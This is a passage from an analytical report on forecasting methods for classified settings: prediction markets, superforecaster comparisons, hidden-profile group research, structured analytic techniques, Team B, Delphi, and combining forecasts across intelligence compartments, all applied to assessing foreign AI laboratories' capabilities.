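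This design has some experimental support. In a randomised experiment with over 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions, Atanasov and colleagues found that markets with this kind of program were more accurate than markets where traders had to find someone to trade with. The advantage seemed largest in markets with few traders.

The program couldn't solve the problem of compartmented information. Trading on a compartmented fact would have moved a price visible to thousands of people outside the compartment, so a careful analyst would probably have avoided that question. The market's record is therefore better evidence about secrets that circulate fairly widely among cleared staff than about the most closely guarded ones.

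The National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint assessments, took over the market for a time, then returned it to IARPA. IARPA decided that running a finished system was outside its research mission, and funding ended in 2020. Analysts had rarely cited the market's forecasts, in large part because of bureaucratic politics. The Council has since announced another crowd forecasting pilot, according to Perry World House's *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods*.

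### The market against the analysts' own reports

Intelligence reports seldom contain numbers, so they are hard to compare with a prediction market's prices. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, took 99 forecasts from 41 reports that analysts from several agencies had agreed on between 2012 and 2014. Their fictional example of a report passage expresses "moderate confidence" that a country will be at greater risk of violence and adds that one group "might seek to confront" another's militia. From such a passage, they would write a question about whether fighting between the groups would kill at least 100 people within a week, including at least ten on each side, before a set date. They left 28 of the questions vaguer, closer to the reports' own language.

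The market's administrators posted the questions. Five experienced analysts who had not written the reports gave four probabilities for each question they handled: their own forecast before reading the report, the probability the report implied, the probability it implied given events since its publication, and their own forecast after reading it. They often disagreed about what a report meant, and on 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, their interpretations differed by 50 percentage points or more.

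| Forecast | Average gap from the outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.302 | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecast before reading | 0.371 | 0.194 |
| What the report implied | 0.416 | 0.252 |
| The same, in light of later events | 0.394 | 0.238 |
| Readers' own forecast after reading | Not given | 0.150 |

The market beat the reports by a wide margin. Its traders also had fresher news, because administrators posted questions between 13 and 237 days after a report came out. If fresher news explained the market's lead, the lead should have grown with the delay. Instead, the lead, measured as the difference in the average gap, shrank from 0.170 for delays of up to 35 days to 0.017 for delays of more than 50. Stastny and Lehner conclude that the forecasting method was mainly responsible. This is reasonable, although the questions with long delays may have differed in other ways.

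Neither the market nor the reports did well in absolute terms. Both overestimated the chance that events would happen. Of the 15 events to which the market gave a probability of around 70%, only four happened, and of the 24 to which the reports gave a similar probability, eight did. Even the market's calibration index of 0.047, where lower is better, was about three times the Canadian analysts'. The questions seem to have been unusually hard.

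The Brier scores in the table come from *Too soon to tell*, a reply by Mandel (2019). He doubted that the readers had measured the reports themselves. A reader who has just written down a personal forecast of 30% will find it hard to ignore that number when judging what someone else's prose implies. The readers' interpretations did follow their own views, with a correlation of 0.52 across all the forecasts. Worse forecasters also made the reports look worse, with a correlation of 0.98 across the five readers between the accuracy of their own forecasts and the accuracy of their interpretations. The interpretations' Brier scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362, so the reports' apparent quality depended heavily on who read them.

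Mandel also noticed that the readers' own forecasts, which the five analysts made alone and before reading, were about as accurate as the market's by Brier score. The two look less evenly matched in the average-gap column, but the Brier score is the fairer comparison because the average gap rewards exaggeration. If an event has a 30% chance, a forecaster who honestly says 30% has an expected gap of 0.42, while one who says 0% has an expected gap of only 0.30.

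The market had other advantages over the reports. Its traders chose their questions, updated their forecasts when they liked and learned how those forecasts turned out, while analysts writing a report usually get a topic and a deadline. Mandel proposed giving the same questions to the market and to analysts or small teams working in the usual way, with some expressing probabilities in approved phrases and others in numbers. His objections mean the 2018 result doesn't prove that markets beat analysts, but they don't show that analysts are better either.

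Everyone in this study had a clearance, so comparing the market with the reports can't show whether access to secrets helps. Comparing each reader's forecasts before and after reading a sensitive report is a better test. The forecasts became more accurate in 113 cases and less accurate in 91, a difference that could easily be chance. Mandel reports a larger improvement in the average score, from 0.194 to 0.150, but there may be an error in the second number. He gives its standard deviation as 0.355, almost the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1 with that average. To produce it, nearly every reader would have had to answer 0% or 100%.

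More encouragingly, in 37 cases a reader's forecast moved away from the probability the report implied, and in 32 of those the new forecast was better. For example, a reader might think a report implied 75% but still cut their own forecast from 60% to 25% because of the evidence in it. The facts in a secret report may be more useful than its conclusions. There are too few cases to be sure, but they are a reason to show forecasters the underlying material as well as the summary.

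### The ACE tournament

While the classified market was running, IARPA also funded the tournament among outsiders that produced the earlier results on superforecasters. The funding programme, Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), began in 2010, and the tournament started a year later. Five university and industry teams recruited volunteers, asked them about world events, and tried to combine their answers into the most accurate forecast. A typical question was whether a leader would leave office by a certain date. The volunteers had no access to secret information.

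The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won so clearly that IARPA stopped working with the other teams. By the end of the first year, it had reached the accuracy IARPA required for the final year. According to Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’*, a researcher from a losing team said her group had concentrated on clever algorithms. Good Judgment first trained its forecasters to recognise common errors of reasoning, put them in teams, and tracked who did well, then combined their answers statistically.

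Individual differences in forecasting skill were also surprisingly consistent in a two-year study by Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in which 743 participants made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 events. The participants scored above the general population in intelligence and political knowledge.

### Where the 30% claim came from

ACE is the source of a famous claim that superforecasters are 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts who can read secrets. In a *Washington Post* column on 1 November 2013, David Ignatius wrote that the top forecasters had "performed about 30 percent better than the average" for analysts with access to intercepts and other secret data. He cited one participant in the project as his source.

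People later cited a study by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, and his colleagues to support the figure in Ignatius's column. The study compared the classified market with Good Judgment on 139 questions between autumn 2013 and early summer 2014, and found that Good Judgment's best method was 34.7% more accurate. But Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler of Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of the project, point out that fewer than a fifth of those questions had closed when the column appeared. Ignatius's figure must have come from something else, perhaps the previous year's results.

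Goldstein's study also did not test superforecasters separately. The winning method drew on a pool of regular forecasters and superforecasters. A 2017 paper by members of the project still described the result as a victory for superforecasters, and Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler acknowledge that imprecise wording on the company's website added to the confusion.

*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review for the consultancy Arb, lets readers separate the differences between the two sides.

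| Forecast | People | Information | Method | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified market | Cleared intelligence staff | Public and secret | Market | 0.23 |
| Good Judgment's market | Volunteers | Public | Market | About the same |
| Good Judgment's simple average | Volunteers | Public | Poll | Notably worse than the classified market |
| Good Judgment's best method | Volunteers, some of them superforecasters | Public | Weighted poll | 0.15 |

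The weighted poll took the latest forecasts, gave more weight to forecasters with better records and certain other traits, and then moved the combined probability closer to 0% or 100%. The volunteers' market had the same sort of people and the same public information, yet did no better than the classified market, so most of the 34.7% gap probably came from how Good Judgment combined its forecasts. Luck is an unlikely explanation. If the difference on each question varied with a standard deviation of 0.15, as in the earlier example, a gap of 0.08 over 139 questions would be about six standard errors. The researchers chose the winning method after seeing the results, but several other methods came within 2% of it.

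Tetlock's account fits this reading. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes him as saying that the project beat the classified market by 25 or 30 percent, about the margin by which superforecasters beat the project's own public market. If so, the classified and public markets were about equally accurate.

Cleared traders did no better than outside volunteers using the same kind of system, but access to secrets may still have helped them, because the two groups also differed in other ways. If secrets improved the traders' score by 0.03, and greater skill and effort improved the volunteers' score by the same amount, the two markets would tie, and a group with both advantages would beat them. Good Judgment's volunteers received gift cards for their time, while intelligence staff traded for points between other duties. Nobody knows how often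 those staff forecast in their own fields. In a comment on the review, Christian Ruhl, who had co-written a white paper on government forecasting, imagined a specialist on the Horn of Africa betting on the price of the rouble.

The study didn't include a weighted poll of cleared analysts on the same questions, which is the comparison that would settle the matter. technicalities and colleagues expect that better aggregation would have helped the analysts too, closing some of the gap. The evidence supports the conclusion that a good way of combining forecasts from public information beat a classified market, but not the broader claim that outsiders are better than insiders who know secrets.

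### Britain's Cosmic Bazaar

The British government avoids part of this problem in Cosmic Bazaar, a forecasting tournament it launched in April 2020. Participants include civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies, who forecast from public information only, even if they see classified reports in their day jobs. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) mentions questions on whether China will invade Taiwan by a particular date, how far Arctic sea ice will retreat and how fast covid rates will fall.

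This lets people from many departments work on the same question and discuss their reasoning without checking each other's clearances. It also gives the government a baseline. If a cleared group answered the same Taiwan question with access to the files, the difference between the two scores would roughly measure how much the files improved the forecasts.

Forecasts made with and without secret information can't be perfectly separated. A diplomat who has read a secret cable can't forget it when forecasting from public information, and may either let it influence the answer or overcorrect to avoid revealing it. To get a baseline unaffected by secrets, a government would have to exclude forecasts from anyone who had worked on the subject with secret material.

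### From geopolitics to AI laboratories

In most of these studies, the outcomes being forecast had not yet been decided. A spy can't steal a decision about whether to invade if the foreign leader hasn't made it, and much of what will shape that decision, such as troop movements and the state of the economy, is at least partly visible. With AI, the fact that settles a question may already exist as a test result on one company's servers.

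Suppose outsiders put the chance of an invasion at 30%, and a sensible reader of a secret report will revise that to either 40% or 20%, with equal probability. Reading the report improves the expected Brier score by 0.01. Now suppose they are forecasting whether a company will announce by March that its model has broken into a defended network. There is a 30% chance that the model has already done so in an internal test. The company will announce a success with 95% probability if it has, and 2% if it hasn't. Outsiders should again say about 30%, but knowing the test result improves the expected score by about 0.18.

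These numbers are invented, but they can be compared with the gap of 0.08 between Good Judgment's best method and the classified market. A gain of that size from combining forecasts better would easily make up for not knowing the secret about the invasion, but not for missing the test result. Even Warren Hatch of Good Judgment told Popular Science that superforecasts add little when there isn't much public information, such as when leaders base their decisions on classified data.

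The traders in the classified market also had the government's secrets, which often aren't the ones needed to forecast AI. Before the companies told the NSA about their progress on code-breaking in the summer of 2026, a Top Secret clearance would probably have helped little in forecasting it. An engineer with no clearance but access to the relevant experiment could have forecast it much better. A study of AI forecasts would have to record which facts each forecaster had seen, because a label such as "cleared" or "insider" covers people who know very different things.

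Knowledge of the subject may also matter more. Generalists did well in the ACE tournament partly because anyone can learn the basics of an election or a border dispute from the news. Some researchers suspect that expertise helps more in machine learning, where a forecaster may need to understand how capabilities grow with computing power. They give that view only a 40% probability, which seems about right given how few studies compare good forecasters with experts. That possibility is a reason to recruit machine-learning researchers who are willing to have their forecasts scored.

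Corrections for past errors may not carry over either. The American market and reports overestimated the probability of dramatic events, so an official using them should have lowered the numbers, while one using the Canadian forecasts should have moved them closer to 0% or 100%. The UK AI Security Institute erred in the opposite direction from the American forecasts when it expected its hardest cyber range to remain unsolved for much longer than it did. An agency that applied the American correction to forecasts of AI capabilities could warn even later.

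A government could test the value of AI secrets using the before-and-after design of the 2018 study. Each forecaster would record a probability, read the company's results, and record another. The improvement would equal two standard errors after about 320 independent questions in the invented invasion example, but after only about seven in the example of the hidden test result. Doubling those numbers would give the study a reasonable chance of detecting the effect. Fourteen questions about unreleased models would take a small group a few months, if the companies agreed to show it the results.

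## Structuring the judgment of a cleared group

People in the same compartment can tell each other everything they know about a question. A company engineer can explain what an unreleased model does, and an intelligence analyst can describe what a rival laboratory is buying. Together they should forecast better than any of them could alone, but in experiments, groups like this often don't, because they spend most of the discussion on facts everyone already knew.

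### Why open discussion misses private facts

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked students in groups of four to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points, four bad and four neutral. The other two each had four good, four bad and eight neutral. In 18 groups every member read all the points, and 83% of these groups chose A. In another 38 groups each member read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, a different two for each person. Together the members still had all the facts, and the researchers had warned them that others in the group might know things they didn't. Only 18% of these groups chose A.

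Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile, because nobody can see the best answer until the members put their private facts together. Discussion didn't correct the students' first impressions. In the version where the facts were split so that candidate B looked best, support for B rose from 61% before discussion to 75% after. The seven groups that chose A each had at least two members who preferred A from the start.

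Part of the explanation is arithmetic. If each person in a group of four has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that only one of them knows has a 30% chance of coming up, while a fact that all four know has a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴). In a group of ten, the chance rises to 97% for a fact everyone knows but stays at 30% for a fact only one person knows. People also tend to mention facts that support what they already think, which makes it even less likely that a private fact will change the group's mind.

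Later studies found the same failure. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 of them in 2012 and found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the facts were split than when everyone had them, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. Larger groups talked for longer and spent more of the time on facts everyone already had. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* reports that most groups still chose wrongly when members had a common goal and were paid for good choices. *HiddenBench* (2025) found the same problem in teams of AI agents, which were right 30.1% of the time when the facts were split, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that had all the facts. Those models are now old, so anyone planning to use a team of agents should repeat the test.

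*How to improve group decision making* (Jarrett, 2009) reports that, in an earlier review of 72 studies and 4,795 groups, groups did better when they were solving a problem with a correct answer than when they were looking for a consensus. A forecasting question with clear resolution rules is closer to the first kind of task, and the person running the meeting should present it that way.

Sharing every fact isn't enough, because people judge new facts by whether they fit their first opinion. Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021), in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*, cite an estimate that almost half of groups would still miss a hidden profile for this reason even if they shared everything. The title quotes a student in one of their experiments who had gone along with other members when they kept mentioning facts that weren't on her sheet. A cleared analyst who doesn't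 want to admit they haven't seen a file could easily do the same.

The easiest remedy is to discuss facts before opinions. In an experiment that Nicholson and colleagues describe, 40% of groups that exchanged facts first solved a hidden profile, compared with 7% of groups that began by saying which option they preferred. Most meetings begin with preferences. In 14 of the 17 student discussions that Nicholson and colleagues examined closely, each member started by naming a choice.

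### Structured analytic techniques

To help make analysts' reasoning explicit and less biased, intelligence agencies use set procedures called structured analytic techniques, such as listing rival hypotheses. Richards Heuer and other CIA veterans developed many of them as optional aids. After the attacks of September 2001 and the mistaken claims about Iraqi weapons, a 2004 US law required analysts to use such techniques, and most training courses now teach them.

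The simplest technique is a **key assumptions check**. The group writes down its current judgment and every premise that must be true for the judgment to hold. It asks why anyone believes each premise, what could make it false, and whether it held in the past but might not now. It then sorts the premises into reliable, reliable with caveats, and unsupported, and looks for evidence on the unsupported ones.

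A forecast that a rival laboratory is a year behind might depend on the premise that its public models are as good as its internal ones. The check is more useful if the group assigns the premise a probability. If the group is 80% sure the premise is true, and would give the rival a 10% chance of having some capability if it is true and a 60% chance if it is false, the forecast should be 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%. A group that assumed the premise was true would have said 10%.

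**Analysis of competing hypotheses**, which Heuer designed, is the best known of the techniques and the one that researchers have tested most. It has eight steps:

1. List all the possible hypotheses.
2. List the significant evidence.
3. Draw a table with the hypotheses as columns and the evidence as rows, and rate how well each item fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent).
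4. Remove evidence that doesn't help to tell the hypotheses apart.
5. Add up only the negative ratings. The hypothesis with the fewest points against it ranks as the most likely.
6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a few critical items meant something else.
7. Report the conclusion.
8. List future events that would support or undermine it.

A cleared group might want to know whether a rival laboratory has a model that can take over a hardened company network without human help. In the invented table below, each figure in brackets is the group's estimate of the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis were true.

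| Evidence | A: has it now | B: will have it within a year | C: is further away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its best public model fails on a hardened test network | −1 (40%) | +2 (80%) | +2 (90%) |
| It has stopped publishing research on hacking | +2 (80%) | +1 (50%) | −1 (20%) |
| One of its engineers told a contact that an internal model had succeeded | +1 (60%) | −1 (10%) | −2 (5%) |
| Hackers linked to its government still use an older foreign model | −1 (30%) | +1 (60%) | +1 (60%) |
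| It is buying more computing power | +1 (70%) | +1 (70%) | +1 (70%) |
| **Total of negative ratings** | **−2** | **−1** | **−3** |

The group removes the row on computing power because that evidence fits every hypothesis equally well. B then has the fewest points against it, so it ranks as the most likely under this technique.

Probability theory gives a different answer. Suppose that before seeing this evidence the group gave A a 25% chance, B 40% and C 35%. If the items are independent of one another under each hypothesis, the group should multiply each starting chance by the likelihoods in its column:

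A: 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.0144

B: 0.40 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.0096

C: 0.35 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.0019

Dividing each by the total gives 56% for A, 37% for B and 7% for C. The two methods give different results mainly because of the engineer's remark, which is six times as likely under A as under B. The rating scale takes only one point from B for this remark, the same as it takes from A for the much weaker evidence about the hackers.

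The remark also shows why step 6 is useful. If the group decides that the engineer was boasting and drops the row, the chance of A falls from 56% to 15%. The alarm depends entirely on one conversation, and the group should say so. Anyone looking only at the negative totals would miss this, because B ranks first with or without the remark.

### What happened when analysts used it

In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) tested the technique on 50 British intelligence analysts, most of them fairly new to the job. They randomly assigned half to receive the usual training and then use the technique. The other half got no training until afterwards and could work however they liked.

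The analysts had to say which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew how common each tribe was and how often its members had each of 12 features, such as speaking a certain language. The researchers used these figures to calculate the correct probabilities, which were 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) then examined the written work of the same 50 people in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, so the two papers amount to one experiment.

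| | Trained in the technique | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the four probabilities | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Total of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the figures on how common each tribe was | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Correlation between ratings of the evidence and its real usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Checked whether a few items decided the answer | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
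| Conclusion matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 that the researchers could check |

The difference in average error could be due to chance. Its margin of error runs from the trained analysts doing 0.02 better to doing 0.11 worse, so a large benefit on this task is unlikely. Neither group did well. Ignoring the evidence and giving every tribe 25% would have produced an average error of about 0.135.

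The trained analysts were much better at recognising which evidence was useful, but their probabilities were no more accurate. Mandel and colleagues suspect that the method leads people to work through the evidence one row at a time and gives them a poor rule for combining the rows. The rule is to count only the evidence against each hypothesis, but just five of the 25 trained analysts did this, while 19 added up the evidence on both sides, which is more sensible.

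Analysts who agree about the evidence can still rank hypotheses differently because they use the rating scale differently. Mandel and colleagues imagine three analysts who all think that five items count weakly against one hypothesis and three items count more strongly against another. All three give the first hypothesis a total of −5, but their totals for the second are −6, −5 and −3, depending on how readily each analyst gives a −2. The second hypothesis therefore comes out as less likely than the first, equally likely or more likely.

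Defenders of the technique can fairly say that real intelligence problems don't come with exact percentages. Mandel and colleagues reply that they see no reason why a method that fails on an easy problem should succeed on a harder one. That reply is strong on weighing evidence but weaker on whether making a list helps analysts think of a possibility they would otherwise have missed. The experiment couldn't test this because the task named all four tribes. It also didn't test how the technique affects a group's discussion, because the analysts worked alone.

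Earlier studies are inconclusive. In one with 24 people, the technique reduced bias among non-analysts but not among analysts. In another, nine groups of three students all used a shared version of the table, and groups whose members began with similar beliefs were more biased than mixed groups. That study had no groups without the table for comparison, but it suggests that a table can't make up for recruiting people who all think alike.

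In *Restructuring structured analytic techniques in intelligence* (2018), Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock argue more broadly that most biases have an opposite, that the techniques push people in only one direction, and that agencies have no measure of when a technique has overcorrected. This matters for analysts who, like the Canadians, are already too cautious. Chang and colleagues also doubt that breaking a problem into many small ratings makes judgments more consistent, since each rating is another chance to be arbitrary. The British experiment supports this doubt, since only one of the 25 trained analysts applied the rating scale consistently.

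### Transparency and audit

*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a RAND review by Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017), points out that the agencies want these techniques to make analysts' reasoning more transparent to the officials who read it, as well as to improve accuracy. Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, values the techniques because they force analysts to set out their reasoning and examine other explanations. An inspector who investigates a missed warning a year later can learn more from a table than from people's memories of a meeting. This matters especially inside a compartment, where very few outsiders can check the work.

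But a record is useful only if it shows how people actually reached their conclusion. In the British experiment, nine of the 25 trained analysts reached a conclusion that differed from their table, so an inspector who read those tables would have learned the wrong reasons. Artner and colleagues, who favour rigorous analysis, also found that the agencies had made little effort to learn whether the techniques improve it.

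The best compromise is probably to keep the table but fill each cell with the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, as in the brackets above. Britain's defence ministry already asks analysts for something close to this, but then tells them to turn the answers into scores and add them up. A spreadsheet can quickly multiply the probabilities instead, and the reader can see which item affects the result most.

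A group should also make sure that its probabilities for competing hypotheses add up to 100%. In the British experiment, dividing each analyst's four numbers by their total would have cut the average error from 0.23 to 0.13. A similar correction followed by averaging all 50 analysts' answers would have cut the original error by 61%, to 0.09. Much of the gain from averaging came from evening out extreme answers, since averaging reduced the error in random numbers by a similar amount. But it also put the tribes in a more accurate order, which it didn't do for random numbers. Averaging the answers of groups of three analysts gave most of the improvement.

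### Devil's advocates and premortems

The next two techniques are meant to make a group challenge its own judgment. In **devil's advocacy**, the group states its preferred judgment and appoints one or two members to build the best case against it from the same evidence. The others answer point by point, and then the group decides whether to change its judgment.

Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but had more personal conflict. The benefit may shrink when the private facts are harder to bring out. In another experiment, having each of three members argue for a different candidate brought out more private facts but did not lead to better decisions.

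Real disagreement works more reliably. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) found that groups whose members all started with the same wrong preference hardly ever solved a hidden profile. Groups whose members disagreed beforehand did much better, even when none of them had started with the right answer, mainly because they discussed the problem more intensely. A group therefore needs people who honestly see the question differently, and it is better to recruit them than to ask someone to pretend.

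In a **premortem**, which the psychologist Gary Klein devised, the leader asks the group to imagine that the forecast date has passed and their judgment has proved wrong. Everyone writes down reasons for the failure, the group reads them out, and then it reconsiders the judgment. The idea is that people work harder to explain something that has happened than something that might happen.

Nicholson and colleagues gave a version of this exercise to groups of four students who had just chosen a candidate for a job. In their first study, 25 of the 56 groups had chosen wrongly, and 11 of those switched to the right candidate. Of the 31 groups that had chosen correctly, 18 switched away, so the number of groups with the right answer fell from 31 to 24.

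The second study's result is more favorable to the exercise. Ten of 33 groups that had started out wrong corrected themselves after it, compared with none of 26 that did a word puzzle instead. But Nicholson and colleagues excluded groups that had started out right, so the comparison can't show how many of those the exercise would have misled. It also can't separate the effect of imagining failure from that of talking about the candidates for longer.

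The studies suggest that a premortem makes people doubt whatever they chose first, which helps if that choice was probably wrong but does harm if it was probably right. A forecasting group can reduce the harm by doing the exercise for both possible outcomes. After estimating a 20% chance that a rival has a capability, members would spend ten minutes explaining why the rival turned out to have it, and another ten explaining why the rival turned out not to. If one set of explanations is much easier to write, the group has a reason to change its estimate.

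### Team B

The most elaborate way to organise disagreement is **competing teams**. Two teams receive the same files, and each works out its own answer. They then exchange drafts and defend them in front of the people who must decide.

The CIA tried this in 1976. Critics thought its annual estimates of Soviet nuclear forces were too mild, and a board of private citizens who advised the president on intelligence proposed that outsiders analyse the same secret evidence. William Colby, the CIA's director, had resisted the idea, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, accepted it. Three outside panels, together known as Team B, studied Soviet air defences, the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and Soviet strategic aims. The panel on aims, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, became the best known.

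Pipes's panel began, in effect, with a key assumptions check. It argued that CIA analysts assumed Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did, and that Soviet military writings suggested otherwise. The challenge was reasonable, and Pipes defended it for the rest of his life.

However, the organisers had picked panel members who already took a darker view of the Soviet Union than the CIA did, so the panel's conclusion was unsurprising. The two sides also met to debate, which mostly tests how well people argue. Fairly junior CIA analysts had to face senior figures such as Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defense, and one CIA official later compared the meeting to a high school football team playing professionals.

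The panel also treated a lack of evidence as a warning. It had found no sign that the Soviet navy could detect submarines without using sound, yet it suggested that the navy might already have deployed a system that did so. If such a system had a 60% chance of leaving some trace, finding no trace should have lowered a 20% estimate that it existed to about 9%. Forecasters assessing any secretive AI laboratory face the same temptation to treat missing evidence as a warning.

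Some of Team B's forecasts were specific enough to check. The panel expected the Soviet Union to have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the real number was about 235. The CIA's estimates from those years were also sometimes too high, but on several points Team B had made them less accurate.

News of the exercise leaked within months, and opponents of arms control used it in public. In 1978 the Senate Intelligence Committee criticised the choice of panel members because they represented only one part of the range of opinion. A government that set up competing teams on Chinese AI today could avoid the worst of this by putting people with different views on both teams, matching the teams in seniority, and having each give probabilities for the same dated questions before the teams meet. The exercise would still take months of work from people who are in short supply, so it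 makes sense only for a few very important questions.

### The Delphi method

Team B's loudest members had a great advantage because everyone met face to face. Researchers at RAND had tried to remove this kind of advantage 25 years earlier, in a secret study for the US Air Force.

In 1951 Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts to think like a Soviet planner and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a set amount. The panel had four economists, a specialist in how buildings withstand bombing, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. They never met as a group. Each answered five questionnaires, about a week apart, and explained their reasoning. Between rounds Dalkey and Helmer passed on information members had asked for and factors others had considered, without saying who had raised them.

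The first answers ranged from 50 bombs to 5,000 and the last from 167 to 360, so the ratio of the highest to the lowest fell from 100 to about 2. Dalkey and Helmer called the procedure the Delphi method. Secrecy kept them from publishing their account until the early 1960s.

The narrower estimates weren't necessarily more accurate, since a panel can agree closely while sharing a mistake, and nobody ever learned the true number. The organisers also chose which information to pass on, which may have steered the panel. Later experiments with checkable answers are more reassuring. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed them in 1999 and found that Delphi groups beat a simple average of separate first answers in 12 studies and lost in two, and beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies and lost in one.

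A cleared group that can meet safely can still discuss its estimates. In 1973, David Gustafson and three colleagues compared several procedures and found that the most accurate was estimate-talk-estimate, in which people estimate alone, talk, and then estimate again. It was more accurate than both ordinary discussion and a form of Delphi in which people saw each other's numbers without any reasons.

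Anca Hanea, Mark Burgman and others at the University of Melbourne later developed a version called IDEA, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Members research a question and answer it alone, see everyone's answers without names, discuss why they differ, and answer again in private. A formula combines the second answers, so the group doesn't have to agree. Hanea and colleagues tried it on questions from the IARPA forecasting tournament and found that people's second answers were generally more accurate than their first.

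Having analysts estimate alone is in some tension with the evidence on hidden profiles. In an experiment that Nicholson and colleagues cite, groups whose members had formed and stated a preference beforehand did worse than groups that learned about the options together. But a cleared analyst who has followed a laboratory for years will arrive with an opinion whether or not anyone asks for it. Writing it down in private at least keeps it from influencing the others and gives the team an estimate to score. It is important to keep the estimates hidden until members have shared what they know.

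### An order of work for eight to twelve people

No experiment has tested the whole sequence below on cleared forecasters, but there is some evidence for each part. The sequence is meant for teams whose members are all allowed to hear every fact. If some facts are in a compartment that only a few members can access, the team has to combine separate estimates instead.

1. **Prepare.** Choose a facilitator who won't forecast and has no stake in the answer. The facilitator tells everyone which member knows about which subject, since experiments found that groups share more private facts when they know this.
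2. **Estimate alone.** Each person reads the file and gives the facilitator a probability, the main reasons for it, and any fact that the others may not have seen. Nobody else sees the numbers yet.
3. **Share the facts.** Split into two groups of four to six, because private facts get lost more easily in a larger one. The facilitator puts up the list of facts, starting with those that only one person reported, and asks about each in turn. Anyone may say "I haven't seen that". Nobody may give an opinion on the answer.
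4. **Check the assumptions and fill in the table.** The two groups come back together and list the premises that matter most. Each person then writes down, alone, how likely each important item of evidence would be under each hypothesis. Items from the same original source go in one row.
5. **Show the numbers without names.** Discussion should concentrate on the widest gaps. If one person says an item is twice as likely under A as under B and another says ten times, they probably know different things about it.
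6. **Imagine both outcomes.** Run the premortem once for yes and once for no. If everyone still agrees closely, ask someone with access who hasn't been in the room to look for a shared mistake.
7. **Estimate alone again.** Members should feel free to stay where they were. The facilitator averages the second estimates, or applies whatever formula the team has chosen in advance, and keeps a record of the reasons, including those of anyone who still disagrees.

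For a routine question, steps 2, 3, 5 and 7 are enough and take perhaps an hour of meeting time. The full sequence takes most of a day.

The team should score both rounds of estimates. If the second estimates are no better than the first after a few dozen settled questions, the team can cancel the meetings and average the estimates people write down alone.

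## Combining forecasts across compartments

A well-run discussion can bring out hidden facts when everyone in the room is allowed to hear them. When each fact is in a separate compartment, the people who know them may not be allowed to talk to each other, and often they can share only a numerical forecast. The right way to combine these forecasts depends on whether the compartments have different evidence or the same evidence from different directions, which can't be determined from the forecasts alone.

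### Three compartments that each say 14%

Suppose a government wants to know whether a foreign laboratory already has a model that can take over a hardened company network. Public information suggests a 5% chance. One compartment has intercepted messages, a second has a spy's report, and a third has a tip from an American company. Each of these is evidence that the laboratory has the model, with a likelihood ratio of 3.

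A 5% chance means odds of 1:19. Each compartment multiplies these odds by 3, gets 3:19, and reports 14%. The average of the three reports is also 14%. But if the pieces of evidence are independent, someone who could see all three would multiply the odds by 3 three times and get 27:19, or 59%.

Now suppose that all three forecasts rest on one engineer's boast to a friend, who repeated it in the intercepted messages and also told the spy and the American company. There is then only one piece of evidence, so 14% is right, although the compartments submit the same three numbers in both cases.

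The arithmetic is easier with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, a lower chance has negative log-odds, and multiplying the odds by 3 adds about 1.10. In the example, the log-odds start at −2.94 and each compartment reports about −1.85. Adding the three compartments' separate evidence to the starting value gives −2.94 + 3 × 1.10 = 0.36, which is a 59% chance.

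Averages of several people's forecasts tend to be too cautious, because each person lacks some of what the others know. A common correction, called extremizing, pushes the average away from 50%, for instance by doubling its log-odds. Good Judgment's winning method in the IARPA tournament included extremizing. In this example, doubling the log-odds gives −3.70, or a probability of 2.4%. That is lower than the officials' estimate before they had any evidence, even though all three pieces of evidence suggest that the laboratory has the model.

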